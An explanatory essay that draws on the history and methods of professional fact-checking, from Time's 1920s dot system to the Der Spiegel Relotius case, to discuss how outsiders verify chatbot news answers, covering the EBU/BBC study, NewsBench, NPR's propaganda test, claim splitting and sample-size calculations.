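# What professional fact-checking teaches about independent verification of AI outputs

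## How fact-checkers work, and who checks AI outputs now

Fact-checkers establish whether the factual statements in a text or speech are true. American magazines began employing them in the 1920s, and since the early 2000s separate organisations have checked politicians' public claims. Answers from AI chatbots now pose the same problem on a larger scale. A chatbot answers a question about an election or a benefit rule in fluent paragraphs, but some of the statements may be false, and most readers cannot tell which. Google counts 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. The Reuters Institute's latest survey found that 10% of people use chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

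Verification here means checking whether the statements in an AI system's output are true and whether their sources support them. It differs from safety testing, in which evaluators look for dangerous abilities or behaviour in the model itself. Verifiers check individual claims, which are single statements that can be true or false on their own. A verifier can be a person, an organisation or another AI system, and its conclusion is called the verdict. A third party is a verifier that neither produced the output nor belongs to the organisation that did, such as a newspaper that checks ChatGPT's answers.

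### Checking before publication

In 1913 the New York *World* set up a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play to handle complaints and track repeat offenders, but it dealt with errors already in print. *Here's How the First Fact-Checkers Were Able to Do Their Jobs* (Fabry, 2017) recounts how *Time*, which launched in 1923, hired people to catch errors before publication. The first was Nancy Ford, a secretarial assistant whose job grew from clipping newspapers to verifying names, dates and basic facts in finished articles. *The New Yorker* began rigorous checking in 1927, after printing a badly inaccurate profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay.

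Briton Hadden, *Time*'s co-founder, set out the procedure in a memo of August 1927. The checker put a dot over each word as she dealt with it. Red meant that she had confirmed the fact in an authoritative source such as a reference book, black that she had it from a newspaper, and green that nobody could check it or that she had accepted it on the author's authority. When she could not verify something, she asked the author about it and they worked out the wording together. The magazine kept every version of the story, with the checking material, at hand for 13 weeks and on file for at least a year. Anyone who opened the file could see how good the evidence was for each word and which words had been accepted on trust.

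*The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, 2018), a survey for the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT, uses the term "magazine model" for checking by someone who works for the publication but had no part in reporting or shaping the story. The checker goes through the story line by line, compares each claim with the writer's source material, and sometimes interviews people again or finds new sources. The separation matters because a writer and an editor who have spent weeks on a story may be too close to it, or may trust a source more than they should.

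By the 1980s, Fabry reports, *Time*'s staff were checking about 2.5 million words a year, with about 250 errors, mostly in details such as titles and dates. That is about one error per 10,000 words, although the count would not include errors that nobody noticed. Patricia Divver, who headed the research department in the early 1940s, had taught her staff to ask whether the facts made sense together, as well as checking each one.

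The checkers lacked standing. Ford and her colleagues, all women, had to challenge writers and editors who were at first all men. Ford remembered this as the fun of the job, but later guidelines called for checkers to phrase their queries in a ladylike tone. The checker, who earned less than the writer, took the blame in weekly error reports regardless of where the mistake had come from.

Most newspapers never checked stories line by line, because that takes too long for breaking news. In what Borel calls the newspaper model, the reporter is responsible for the facts. Editors look for doubtful claims and gaps in the sourcing, and copy editors may check spellings, statistics and place names against written sources. Even for technical stories, only a minority of outlets use the magazine model. In Borel's survey of science journalism, which covered mainly American publications, 34% of outlets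 gave the work to designated fact-checkers and 15% to copy editors. About half left it to the journalists and editors who had produced the story.

### Checking what others have said

Public fact-checking grew out of journalists' dissatisfaction with their own political coverage. After the 1988 US presidential race, many felt that they had let deceptive advertisements go unchallenged, according to Lucas Graves, a scholar of the movement whom Fabry quotes. Coverage of the run-up to the Iraq War deepened the feeling. Snopes started in the 1990s and at first dealt with urban legends. FactCheck.org, a project of the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, followed in 2003 as a full-time checker of political claims, and a Florida newspaper launched PolitiFact in 2007. Many such organisations around the world now belong to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which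 the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, set up in 2015. The network holds its signatories to a common code of principles.

Fact-checking organisations choose a claim that someone has already made in public, research it, and publish a verdict. If a politician made the claim, they can ask the politician's office for its evidence, but the office doesn't have to answer.

| | Magazine checking | Newspaper model | Public fact-checking |
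|---|---|---|---|
| When do they check? | Before publication | Before publication | After the claim is public |
| How much do they check? | Every line | Doubtful points, plus names, figures and places | Selected claims |
| Do they see the author's notes? | Yes, and they may call the author's sources | The reporter has them; editors can ask | No, unless the speaker hands them over |
| Can they delay publication? | Yes, while a query is open, though an editor decides in the end | Yes, editors can send the reporter back for more | No |
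| Who employs them? | The publication | The publication | An outside body, such as a charity, a university centre or a news organisation |

Magazine fact-checkers see the most of the work behind a claim, but they are also the least independent of the people they check. Public fact-checkers, who have no obligations to the speaker, work only from the finished claim.

### Who checks AI outputs

A chatbot answers within seconds, so third-party verifiers, like public fact-checkers, can only check the text after it has been delivered. Unlike politicians' speeches, most conversations with chatbots are private, so verifiers ask the chatbot their own questions and check its answers. Their results therefore depend on the questions they ask.

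Two such tests came out within two days of each other in August 2026 and left opposite impressions. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online. Several models gave misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had already published its own check. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, wrote 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, which were put to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, though the AI summaries above search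 results did worse. Both results can be true, since a chatbot can be good at resisting well-known state propaganda and poor at judging a fake picture that appeared yesterday.

Full Fact has since turned its trial into a fixed benchmark that it repeats. For ten weeks its staff put the same questions to leading models every day. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they annotated the answers to 22 questions by hand. They scored factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency from day to day, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions. The answers to many questions were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic topics. But models gave outdated figures as current, and several stated rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four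 nations.

Universities and research institutes do similar work with larger sets of questions and less reading by hand. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions from same-day BBC reports in six regional services over two weeks in February 2026. The best systems scored above 90% when they could choose among listed answers, and lost 11–13% when they had to write their own. The BBC's reports served as the answer key. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a case in which BBC Hindi had given India's share of the world's merchant mariners as 7%, so a model that answered 10%, from an industry website, was wrong according to the key. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested 11 models on a set of more than 22,000 questions and answers it built from the British government's website.

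### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest checks of AI answers by journalists. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes 30 core questions drawn from real audience searches, such as why Justin Trudeau had resigned. The organisers did not choose the questions to trip up the assistants. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put them, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. One broadcaster worked in two languages, so there were 23 sets of 30 questions to four assistants, or 2,760 possible answers. The journalists rated 2,709 of them.

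The 271 journalists rated each answer without knowing which assistant had written it. They marked its accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (adding a point of view absent from the source) and context as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant inaccuracy was one that could materially mislead the reader. Project teams then checked whether the journalist had evidence for each significant issue and had categorised it correctly.

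Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, ahead of accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. For example, when Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented remarks from a satirical Radio France programme as fact and altered the wording of a quotation from it. It linked to a video by a British newspaper that contained none of the information.

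Radio France could catch the altered quotation because it had its own transcript. When an assistant drew on the broadcasters' journalism, they were better placed than an ordinary public fact-checker because they held the originals. Although they were third parties, they also had a stake in the outcome. In the same document, the EBU and the BBC call for more control over how AI companies use publishers' work and for regulators to consider the prominence of public service news. The EBU published its definitions and the counts for each assistant, which makes it easier for others to judge how much that stake matters.

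The figures describe the assistants of mid-2025, when ChatGPT defaulted to GPT-4o and Gemini to Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity offered free users no choice of model. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the later one. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No third round appears to have followed by early December 2026, and Advanced Television's account of a July 2026 EBU statement still gave the October 2025 figures.

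### NewsBench

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, divided the labour differently. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 3,135 prompts on politics and current events. About half come from places where people discuss politics, such as Reddit, experts wrote another quarter, and the rest are synthetic. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set the standards for a good answer. Specialists applied these standards to sample answers, and senior experts settled the specialists' disagreements. Forum AI then adjusted AI judges, which are AI systems that evaluate AI outputs, until their verdicts came close enough to the experts'.

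The judges rated about 12,500 answers from four models as they stood on 10 May 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3. All four had web search and ran at high reasoning effort. For factuality, one system split each answer into separate, checkable claims, and another looked for evidence on each. This is close to magazine checking, which aims for a verdict on every checkable statement, but it was done from outside and without the author's notes. A claim counted as false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and ambiguous or disputed claims counted as true. Even so, experts agreed only moderately on which claims were false, and the AI judge rejected some claims that the experts accepted.

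Forum AI is a third party to all four developers, but its judge of factual claims runs on two OpenAI models, one of which is GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 therefore helped to grade its own answers, which scored best. Those answers may well have been the most accurate, but a judge can have the same blind spots as the model it is judging.

Between 0.85% and 4.30% of claims were false, depending on the model. The last column of the table below shows the chance that an answer contains at least one false claim, calculated from the published figures. If an answer contains *n* claims, and each is false with probability *p* independently of the others, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Claude Opus 4.7, it is 1 − 0.957^17, or about 53%.

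| Model | Claims per answer | Claims that are false | Answers with a false claim | Answers with a false claim if errors fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% | 53% |

The observed shares are somewhat lower than the calculated ones, as expected if errors cluster in the same answers and answers vary in length. Grok's claims were false less often than Claude's, but slightly more of Grok's answers contained a false claim because Grok made more claims per answer.

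### Why 45% and 4% can both be right

Much of the gap between the two headline results arises because they count different things. The broadcasters counted answers with a fault, while Forum AI counted false claims, which gives lower figures. If a long answer makes seventeen claims and gets one date wrong, the whole answer is faulty but only one claim in seventeen is false. NewsBench's own range is 9% to 43% when counted by answer.

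The two studies also count different faults. The broadcasters counted an answer with no sources as having a significant issue, even if every statement in it was true. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, which raised its overall rate of significant issues to 76%, about double that of any other assistant. But Gemini had the lowest rate of significant inaccuracies in the EBU's counts. Journalists found them in 94 of its 675 answers, or 14%, compared with 16% to 20% for the other three assistants.

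The difference in error thresholds has the opposite effect on the comparison. Forum AI's judges count any clearly false claim, and *Introducing NewsBench* mentions stock prices that were off by a few dollars. A journalist in the broadcasters' study could have classed such an error as a minor issue. In the EBU's counts, 48% of answers had a minor or significant inaccuracy, and that is the figure to compare with NewsBench's 9% to 43%. The remaining difference could have several causes, because the broadcasters tested free products in mid-2025, while Forum AI tested stronger models at high effort a year later, with different questions and a different kind of verifier. These two studies don't show how much of the difference is due to improvement in the models.

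Forum AI's launch post reports a much higher figure from the same answers, a 90% chance that a chatbot's answer about the US midterm elections is materially flawed. A flaw may be a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet. No later NewsBench results appear to have come out by early December 2026, so both the 90% and the 0.85% describe models from May.

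## Choosing which outputs and claims to check

The broadcasters and Forum AI had to choose their questions before they had any answers to check, and their results depend on those choices. Public fact-checkers also have to choose what to check, unlike magazine checkers, who check every line. Anyone who verifies AI outputs has to choose which answers to examine and which statements in each answer count as claims.

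### How magazines and public fact-checkers select

At *The Atlantic*, checkers start by marking up the whole article. In *Word by Word, Line by Line*, Rolzhausen (2023) describes checking "What ISIS Really Wants", a 2015 feature by Graeme Wood. She underlined every fact that needed checking in red pencil and ticked each one once she had confirmed it. *Atlantic* checkers cover everything from single details and quotations to broad generalisations. She starred legally risky passages for triple-checking, and she asks every author what they are most worried about. The stars and the author's worries help her decide which passages need extra effort, but she also checks the facts that look safe.

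Some of these facts are in words that a casual reader would pass over. Wood's draft cited friends of Musa Cerantonio, an Australian known for guiding foreigners to Islamic State. Cerantonio told Rolzhausen that he knew the person in question from chat rooms, and the magazine changed the line. In Pacific Standard's *Is There a Good Way to Fact-Check Public Figures in Real Time?*, a magazine checker recalls asking a company's founder whether his prosthetic testicles for neutered dogs came singly or in pairs, because one word in an article about pet spending depended on the answer. Rolzhausen reports that checking at this depth takes a few hours for a very short article and can take months for a complex one.

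Public fact-checkers cannot check everything a politician says this way, so they need rules for what to leave out. According to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, PolitiFact asks whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it may mislead, whether it matters, whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether an ordinary person would wonder if it was true. Doubt plays a large part in the choice. PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, said that his staff would check an official or talk show host they thought was wrong (quoted in Smart Politics, 2011). PolitiFact says it always looks for bad information, and it rejects any formula for how many checks each party should get. FactCheck.org's writers usually drop a claim once it turns out to be true. The *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column relies heavily on tips from readers.

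These rules are sensible for a newsroom, since few readers want a ruling on something obviously true, but they have a large effect on the totals. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared two records of Donald Trump's first term. The *Post* tried to log every false or misleading claim he made in public and recorded 30,573. PolitiFact applied its usual selection and rated 938 statements, some of them true. The share of Trump's statements that were false can't be calculated from either number, because PolitiFact picked statements partly for looking doubtful and the *Post* didn't count the true ones.

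### The dispute over selected claims

The political scientists Uscinski and Butler (2013) argued in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* that fact-checkers' methods, including how they select statements, would not survive scientific scrutiny. The selection problem is clearest in scorecards that give the percentage of a politician's statements rated false. Current Affairs' *Why PolitiFact’s “True/False” Percentages Are Meaningless* (2016) points out that a random sample of Trump's sentences would include plain ones such as "My father was in real estate", which PolitiFact has no reason to check.

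Suppose a politician makes 1,000 checkable statements, of which 50 are false. Fact-checkers spot half of the false ones and also check 25 true ones that sounded doubtful. Their scorecard shows that 50% of the checked statements were false, although only 5% of all 1,000 were. A politician who told twice as many falsehoods could end up with the same scorecard.

Researchers have interpreted the same pattern in opposite ways. Lucas Graves recounts in the Columbia Journalism Review that John Sides, a political scientist, counted a few dozen PolitiFact ratings on health care reform in 2009. Republican statements received the two worst ratings almost three times as often as Democratic ones, and Sides concluded that the reform's opponents had been less honest. Two years later, Eric Ostermeier found the same ratio in more than 500 ratings and concluded that PolitiFact was singling out Republicans.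 Sides later changed his mind. He wrote in Washington Monthly's *Is Politifact Biased Against Republicans* (2013) that the data fit many interpretations, because PolitiFact does not choose statements at random.

Michelle Amazeen (2015), a communication scholar, defended the fact-checkers in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*. She replied that Uscinski and Butler had taken their examples from several outlets, some of which did not check facts regularly or consistently, so their evidence suffered from the selection effects they were complaining about. She also accused them of overgeneralising, and offered a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent with one another. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases.

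Amazeen's reply weakens the broader charge that fact-checking is worthless, but it does not answer the sampling objection. Two organisations can agree on every claim they both check and still know nothing about the claims they both ignored. Adair did not claim otherwise. In a letter that Graves quotes, he wrote, "We are journalists, not social scientists," and said that PolitiFact does not try to measure which party lies more.

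Graves takes a middle position, which seems right. Fact-checkers skip what is obviously true, avoid opinions and favour claims that seem important or outlandish, so their selection is biased in a known direction. A very bad record over many checks can still reveal a habit of making flagrantly false claims, though it can't show how often the speaker makes such claims. For example, Michele Bachmann, then a Republican member of Congress, had 59 PolitiFact ratings, and 60% of them were in the two worst categories.

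Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) later tested how fact-checkers choose speakers. In *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, they counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021, including the many who received none. Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to be checked once other differences were accounted for. Fame mattered far more, and 20% of members received 90% of the checks. The researchers suggest that fact-checkers add a random sample of members, drawn separately by state and seniority so that no group is left out. They also suggest publishing which statements fact-checkers considered and how they decided what was checkable. Verifiers of AI outputs could adopt both proposals unchanged.

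### Choosing the outputs

A false-claim rate depends on which answers are checked. To find out how often ordinary users receive false information, a verifier would need a random sample of real conversations, which the AI companies hold. Outsiders have to assemble their own questions, either by collecting ones that people really ask, having experts write hard ones, or writing questions designed to elicit false answers.

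The broadcasters' study used real questions. According to the EBU, the organisers started with the most common search questions from BBC audiences, added data of their own, and kept the 30 questions on which the most participating broadcasters had published something. They had to settle the list well in advance, so it included fewer breaking stories, which assistants are known to struggle with. The list therefore favours large, well-covered stories and probably makes the assistants look better than they would on news questions in general. People may also phrase questions to a chatbot differently from how they phrase searches.

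The choice of questions strongly affects a test's results. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A test made up of questions like the World Cup one would have given a reassuring overall result for the same assistants.

The request to use each broadcaster's own reporting also limits what the study can show. The organisers added it to see how assistants treat the broadcasters' journalism, but assistants still drew on other publishers, and the journalists did not mark them down for it. Ordinary users would seldom make such a request, and many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test. The request may have reduced errors by steering assistants towards good reporting, or increased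 them by giving assistants more chances to misquote a broadcaster. The study didn't test assistants without the request, so we can't tell which effect was larger. The 45% is therefore a good guide to how often assistants go wrong when asked for a public broadcaster's reporting, but a weaker guide to everyday use.

Questions written by experts expose failures that a few hundred ordinary questions might miss. Wilde and colleagues used them in NewsBench to probe rare but important weaknesses, including loaded wording and politically sensitive cases. They added the synthetic prompts to cover new events and balance the political slant of the set. Because NewsBench mixes these with real questions, its overall result depends on the proportions. Suppose a model gets 10% of ordinary questions and 40% of hard ones wrong. Its overall error rate would be 25% on a test with equal numbers of each, but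 13% on a test with one hard question in ten. If the verifier publishes a separate result for each kind of question, readers can work out the overall rate for whatever mixture they think is realistic.

Every question in the NPR and NewsGuard test was about a false story. NewsGuard supplied 15 such stories, all of which began circulating in December 2025 or later, with its own fact-check of each. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question, which asked whether the event had happened, and one leading question, which assumed it had and asked why. NPR checked the gist of each answer against NewsGuard's fact-checks and did not try to verify every sentence.

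An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and NPR called anything in between muddled. Huo reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. Google's AI summaries usually debunked them too, but Bing's failed more than half the time.

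Google objected that such questions are "rare" and do not represent normal use. The objection is fair if someone reads the result as the share of everyday answers that contain propaganda. But rare questions are worth testing when a wrong answer would do harm. *The Atlantic* similarly puts stars beside its riskiest passages. Traps are also good for comparing products, because every product is tested on the same false stories and the verifier already knows the answers.

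Trap questions become less useful once a developer has seen them, however. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for those questions, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. If NPR repeated the same questions, it might find an improvement that did not extend to others. A verifier can guard against this by keeping some questions secret or writing new ones. Forum AI replaces about 500 of its prompts each month, mainly to keep up with the news, which should also help.

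How refusals are counted can also decide the result of a trap test. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports another NewsGuard audit, in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond. NewsGuard can reasonably count a refusal as a failure, since it leaves the user without the correction. But a verifier checking claim by claim would find nothing wrong with a refusal, because it contains no false claims. The broadcasters left refusals out, which made little difference because assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

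A verifier with a limited budget could use most of it on a random sample of realistic questions, to estimate the error rate, and the rest on hard questions and traps. The two sets of results need to be kept separate, because if the verifier adds the traps to the random sample, the combined rate will depend on which traps were chosen, just as a politician's scorecard depends on which statements the fact-checkers chose.

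### Splitting an answer into claims

Once verifiers have chosen the answers, they can check everything in them, as magazine checkers do. To count errors, they must first divide each answer into claims. Wilde and colleagues follow FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), two research methods for judging long AI answers by checking their individual statements. An AI model first lists everything in the answer that might be checkable. A filter then keeps only claims that stand alone, are specific enough to verify, make a single assertion, and preserve the answer's meaning without adding or omitting anything.

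Gemini's answer to Radio France about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute is short enough to check by hand. It cited a Radio France segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts", quoted it twice, and then referred to a Wikipedia page about controversies surrounding Musk.

| Criterion | Candidate that fails | Version that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Stands alone | This page mentions an accusation of a Nazi salute. | A Wikipedia page on controversies surrounding Elon Musk mentions an accusation of a Nazi salute at Donald Trump's inauguration rally in 2025. |
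| Specific | The Wikipedia page references sources. | None, because the answer does not say which sources |
| Single assertion | The segment contains a joke about Musk's right arm and the words "very explicit, it's not a Nazi hello, no, no". | Two claims, one for each quotation, both naming the segment |
| Faithful | Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute. | According to a Radio France segment, Elon Musk allegedly gave a Nazi salute. |

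The last column contains four claims. A fifth is that Radio France broadcast the segment on YouTube. Gemini also wrote that, according to the Wikipedia page, the gesture was part of Musk's appeals to white supremacist, anti-Semitic and conspiracy theorist communities. Each community counts as a separate claim, which brings the total to eight.

One of the eight claims is clearly wrong, because Gemini altered the "very explicit" quotation. The false-claim rate is therefore 12.5%. If the extractor had kept the three communities together, the same answer would have yielded six claims and a rate of 17%. Two verifiers who split answers differently can't compare their false-claim rates, even if they agree about every fact.

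The worst fault in the answer is that Gemini used satire as fact, but this fault does not appear in any of the eight claims. The segment did contain a joke about Musk's arm, so that claim passes. The broadcasters caught the problem because they rated the answer as a whole.

NewsBench reduces this loss by giving its AI judge the original question, the full answer and the date along with each claim, so the judge can tell what an ambiguous word refers to. But the judge still rates each claim separately, so an answer that misleads by combining true statements can pass.

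The public fact-checker PolitiFact sometimes gives one rating to a statement that contains several facts, after looking at each part. Uscinski and Butler object to treating several facts as if they were one. Splitting the statement into separate claims meets their objection, but someone still has to judge the overall impression the whole statement gives. PolitiFact's principles call for that judgment, since its staff consider what the speaker said before and after the claim and what question prompted it.

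The order of the claims matters as well. In the NPR test, someone asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. It replied that the claim came from a report in the magazine *Le Point*, but the magazine had published no such report. A network of pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A list of claims gives the false attribution and the accurate caution equal weight, although many readers would have stopped before they reached the caution. NPR's scoring accounts for order because it includes how the answer begins. After recording a verdict on each claim, a verifier can add one on the whole answer in little extra time.

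### How many claims and answers to check

The EBU reports that a journalist could need several hours to work through a single answer, so a verifier needs to know how few will do. Suppose that about 3% of a model's claims are false, and the verifier wants an estimate that falls within one percentage point of the true rate 95% of the time. If the claims are independent, the number required is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

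where *p* is the expected false-claim rate and *d* is the margin of error. With *p* = 0.03 and *d* = 0.01, this comes to 3.84 × 0.0291 / 0.0001, or about 1,120 claims. At 17 claims per answer, the verifier would need only 66 answers.

But claims in the same answer are not independent. If a chatbot wrongly accepted that Ukraine had bombed the monastery in Kyiv, anything it said about Ukraine's motives would be wrong too. The verifier therefore learns less from the seventeenth claim in an answer than from the first claim in a new one. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims per answer. The within-answer correlation, *ρ*, is 0 if claims in the same answer are no more alike than claims in different answers, and 1 if every answer is either wholly true or wholly false. With 17 claims per answer and a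 correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 16 × 0.1 = 2.6, so the verifier needs 2.6 times as many claims, or about 2,900 from 170 answers.

| Within-answer correlation | Design effect | Claims needed | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,120 | 66 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 2,010 | 118 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2,910 | 171 |
| 0.3 | 5.8 | 6,480 | 381 |
| 1 | 17.0 | 19,000 | 1,118 |

Checking 171 answers at two hours each would take one person more than eight working weeks. The calculation covers only the error due to chance in which answers are sampled, and the verifier's mistakes add to that error.

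NewsBench gives some idea of how large the correlation is. Wilde and colleagues found errors in 41% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers, compared with the 53% expected if errors were independent. If every answer had exactly 17 claims, a correlation of about 0.05 would explain the difference under the usual beta-binomial model, in which each answer has its own error rate. The real correlation may be lower, because uneven answer lengths may explain part of the gap. So 0.1 is a cautious figure for planning, though other models and subjects could differ.

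Clustering also means that, for the same number of false claims, users see fewer faulty answers but more false claims in each. By Claude's figures, a faulty answer contains roughly 1.8 false claims on average, compared with 1.4 if errors were independent. A false-claim rate doesn't show this, so a verifier should also publish the share of answers that contain an error.

When errors cluster, the verifier can save work by checking fewer claims per answer. If the verifier picks five claims at random from each answer, the design effect falls to 1.4, and about 1,570 claims from 313 answers give the same precision as 2,910 claims from 171 answers. This nearly halves the work if looking up claims is the slow part and new answers are easy to get, as they are with a chatbot. But the verifier can no longer directly count how many answers are free of errors.

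Verifiers need larger samples for more accurate models. GPT-5.5's false-claim rate on NewsBench was 0.85%, so a margin of one point would be wider than the rate. The verifier would need about 5,200 independent claims to estimate the rate to within a quarter of a point. With 14 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same answer, the verifier would need about 11,800 claims from 850 answers. NewsBench could include more than 3,000 answers from each model only because AI judges checked them.

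Answers to the same question also tend to resemble one another. The broadcasters' 2,709 answers came from 30 questions, or about 90 answers to each. A correlation of 0.05 between answers to the same question would roughly fit the spread between the trade war and World Cup questions, and would give a design effect of about 5.5. The 2,709 answers would then carry as much information as about 500 independent ones, and the margin around the 45% would grow from about two points to more than four. Narrowing it would take new questions, because having more journalists rate more answers to the same 30 would hardly help.

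The NPR test is much smaller. If a chatbot debunks three-quarters of the stories, 30 independent questions would give a margin of error of about 15 points either way. But the questions come in pairs about the same story. If both questions in a pair always had the same outcome, the test would effectively have only 15 questions, and the margin would be about 22 points. Comparisons between chatbots are somewhat more reliable because all of them were asked the same questions, but a ten-point gap between two of them could easily be luck.

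## Tracing a claim back to its source

Once verifiers have a list of claims, they need to find out where each one came from. A magazine checker starts by asking the writer. In his 2002 lecture *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*, Canby describes the routine he oversaw as head of the magazine's checking department. The checker asks how the writer put the piece together, takes it apart using the writer's sources and the department's own, and then reassembles it.

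### The magazine procedure

The checker needs the writer's sources and, ideally, an annotated draft, a copy of the article with the source of each statement marked on it. Until the 1990s, *New Yorker* writers handed over books, clippings and phone numbers but kept their notes to themselves. The magazine began to insist on notes, tapes and transcripts after Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued over a 1983 profile and accused its author, Janet Malcolm, of rearranging and even fabricating quotations. A court cleared Malcolm of libel in 1994.

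Notes are useful but can be incomplete or wrong. Nobody writes as fast as people talk, so a reporter's notebook holds key words and fragments. People also often say the most important thing after the reporter has put the notebook away. Some writers gave Canby's department notes that they had clearly written up later, and one who disliked the new rule handed in a notebook full of scrawls. So the checkers read the notes and telephone the people in the story. They check the information in a quotation but never read the quotation aloud, because people who dislike how they sound tend to say they meant something else. If an engineer told the writer that a dam had three cracks, the checker would ask the engineer how many cracks the dam has.

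For each statement, the checker asks "How do we know?" and repeats the question for each answer until reaching a primary source, the document, dataset or witness that the fact first came from. A book or newspaper article is rarely a primary source, since its author usually got the fact from somewhere else and may have got it wrong. When the *New Yorker* writer John McPhee relied on a US Geological Survey report, the checker made sure he had read it correctly.

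McPhee described a much longer trail in "Checkpoints", a 2009 essay in the magazine. For a 1973 article on nuclear material, the physicist John Wheeler had told him that a Japanese incendiary balloon shut down a wartime reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, that was making plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Wheeler had worked at Hanford, but the magazine would have cut the story if nobody else could confirm it. The checker, Sara Lippincott, phoned one person after another until, close to the deadline, she got the name of a site manager who had retired to Florida. He was out shopping, so she asked the police to find him. He called back from a phone booth and confirmed that a balloon had come down on a power line that fed the reactor.

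Sometimes a checker has no one to call, because only the writer saw or heard what happened. Checkers mark such a passage "on author", which means the magazine is printing it on the writer's word. *Time*'s green dots served the same purpose in the 1920s. The mark lets an editor see how much of a story depends on trust, though it doesn't make the passage more reliable.

### What Der Spiegel took on trust

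The German weekly *Der Spiegel* had one of the largest fact-checking departments in the world, yet for years it printed stories that its reporter Claas Relotius had partly or largely invented. He had written or contributed to about 60 articles for the magazine and its website by the time it exposed him in December 2018. Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), the final report of a three-member commission, explains how his inventions got through.

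The department's main job was to catch factual errors, and its rules were softer for reportage than for news. Descriptions of places and social settings needed only limited checking. Much of Relotius's work was in effect "on author", since he attributed much of what nobody could verify to his own observation or to files he said he had seen on the spot. The checkers did not contact the people in the stories, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019), and editors accepted his excuses that he had forgotten or mislaid his notes or recordings.

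The department's organisation made this worse. Specialists normally checked articles in their own fields, but one man checked the stories from Relotius's section, wherever they were set. He seldom consulted the specialists, and colleagues noticed that the manuscripts he checked had unusually few corrections. Relotius also steered the checking by asking for help with minor details he was "unsure" of and saying that others didn't need to be looked up because he had them from the local police.

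Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter, exposed Relotius. In November 2018 the two shared a story about migrants heading for the US border and a militia waiting for them. Moreno noticed that a man Relotius called Chris Jaeger appeared in the *New York Times* as Chris Maloof. Moreno sent his evidence to the checker, who replied that he was responsible only for the normal verification of the text and otherwise had to believe the author. Editors passed Moreno's later, fuller complaint to Relotius, who wrote a rebuttal. The commission points out that someone could have contacted Maloof through his Instagram profile or phoned the photographer who took his picture.

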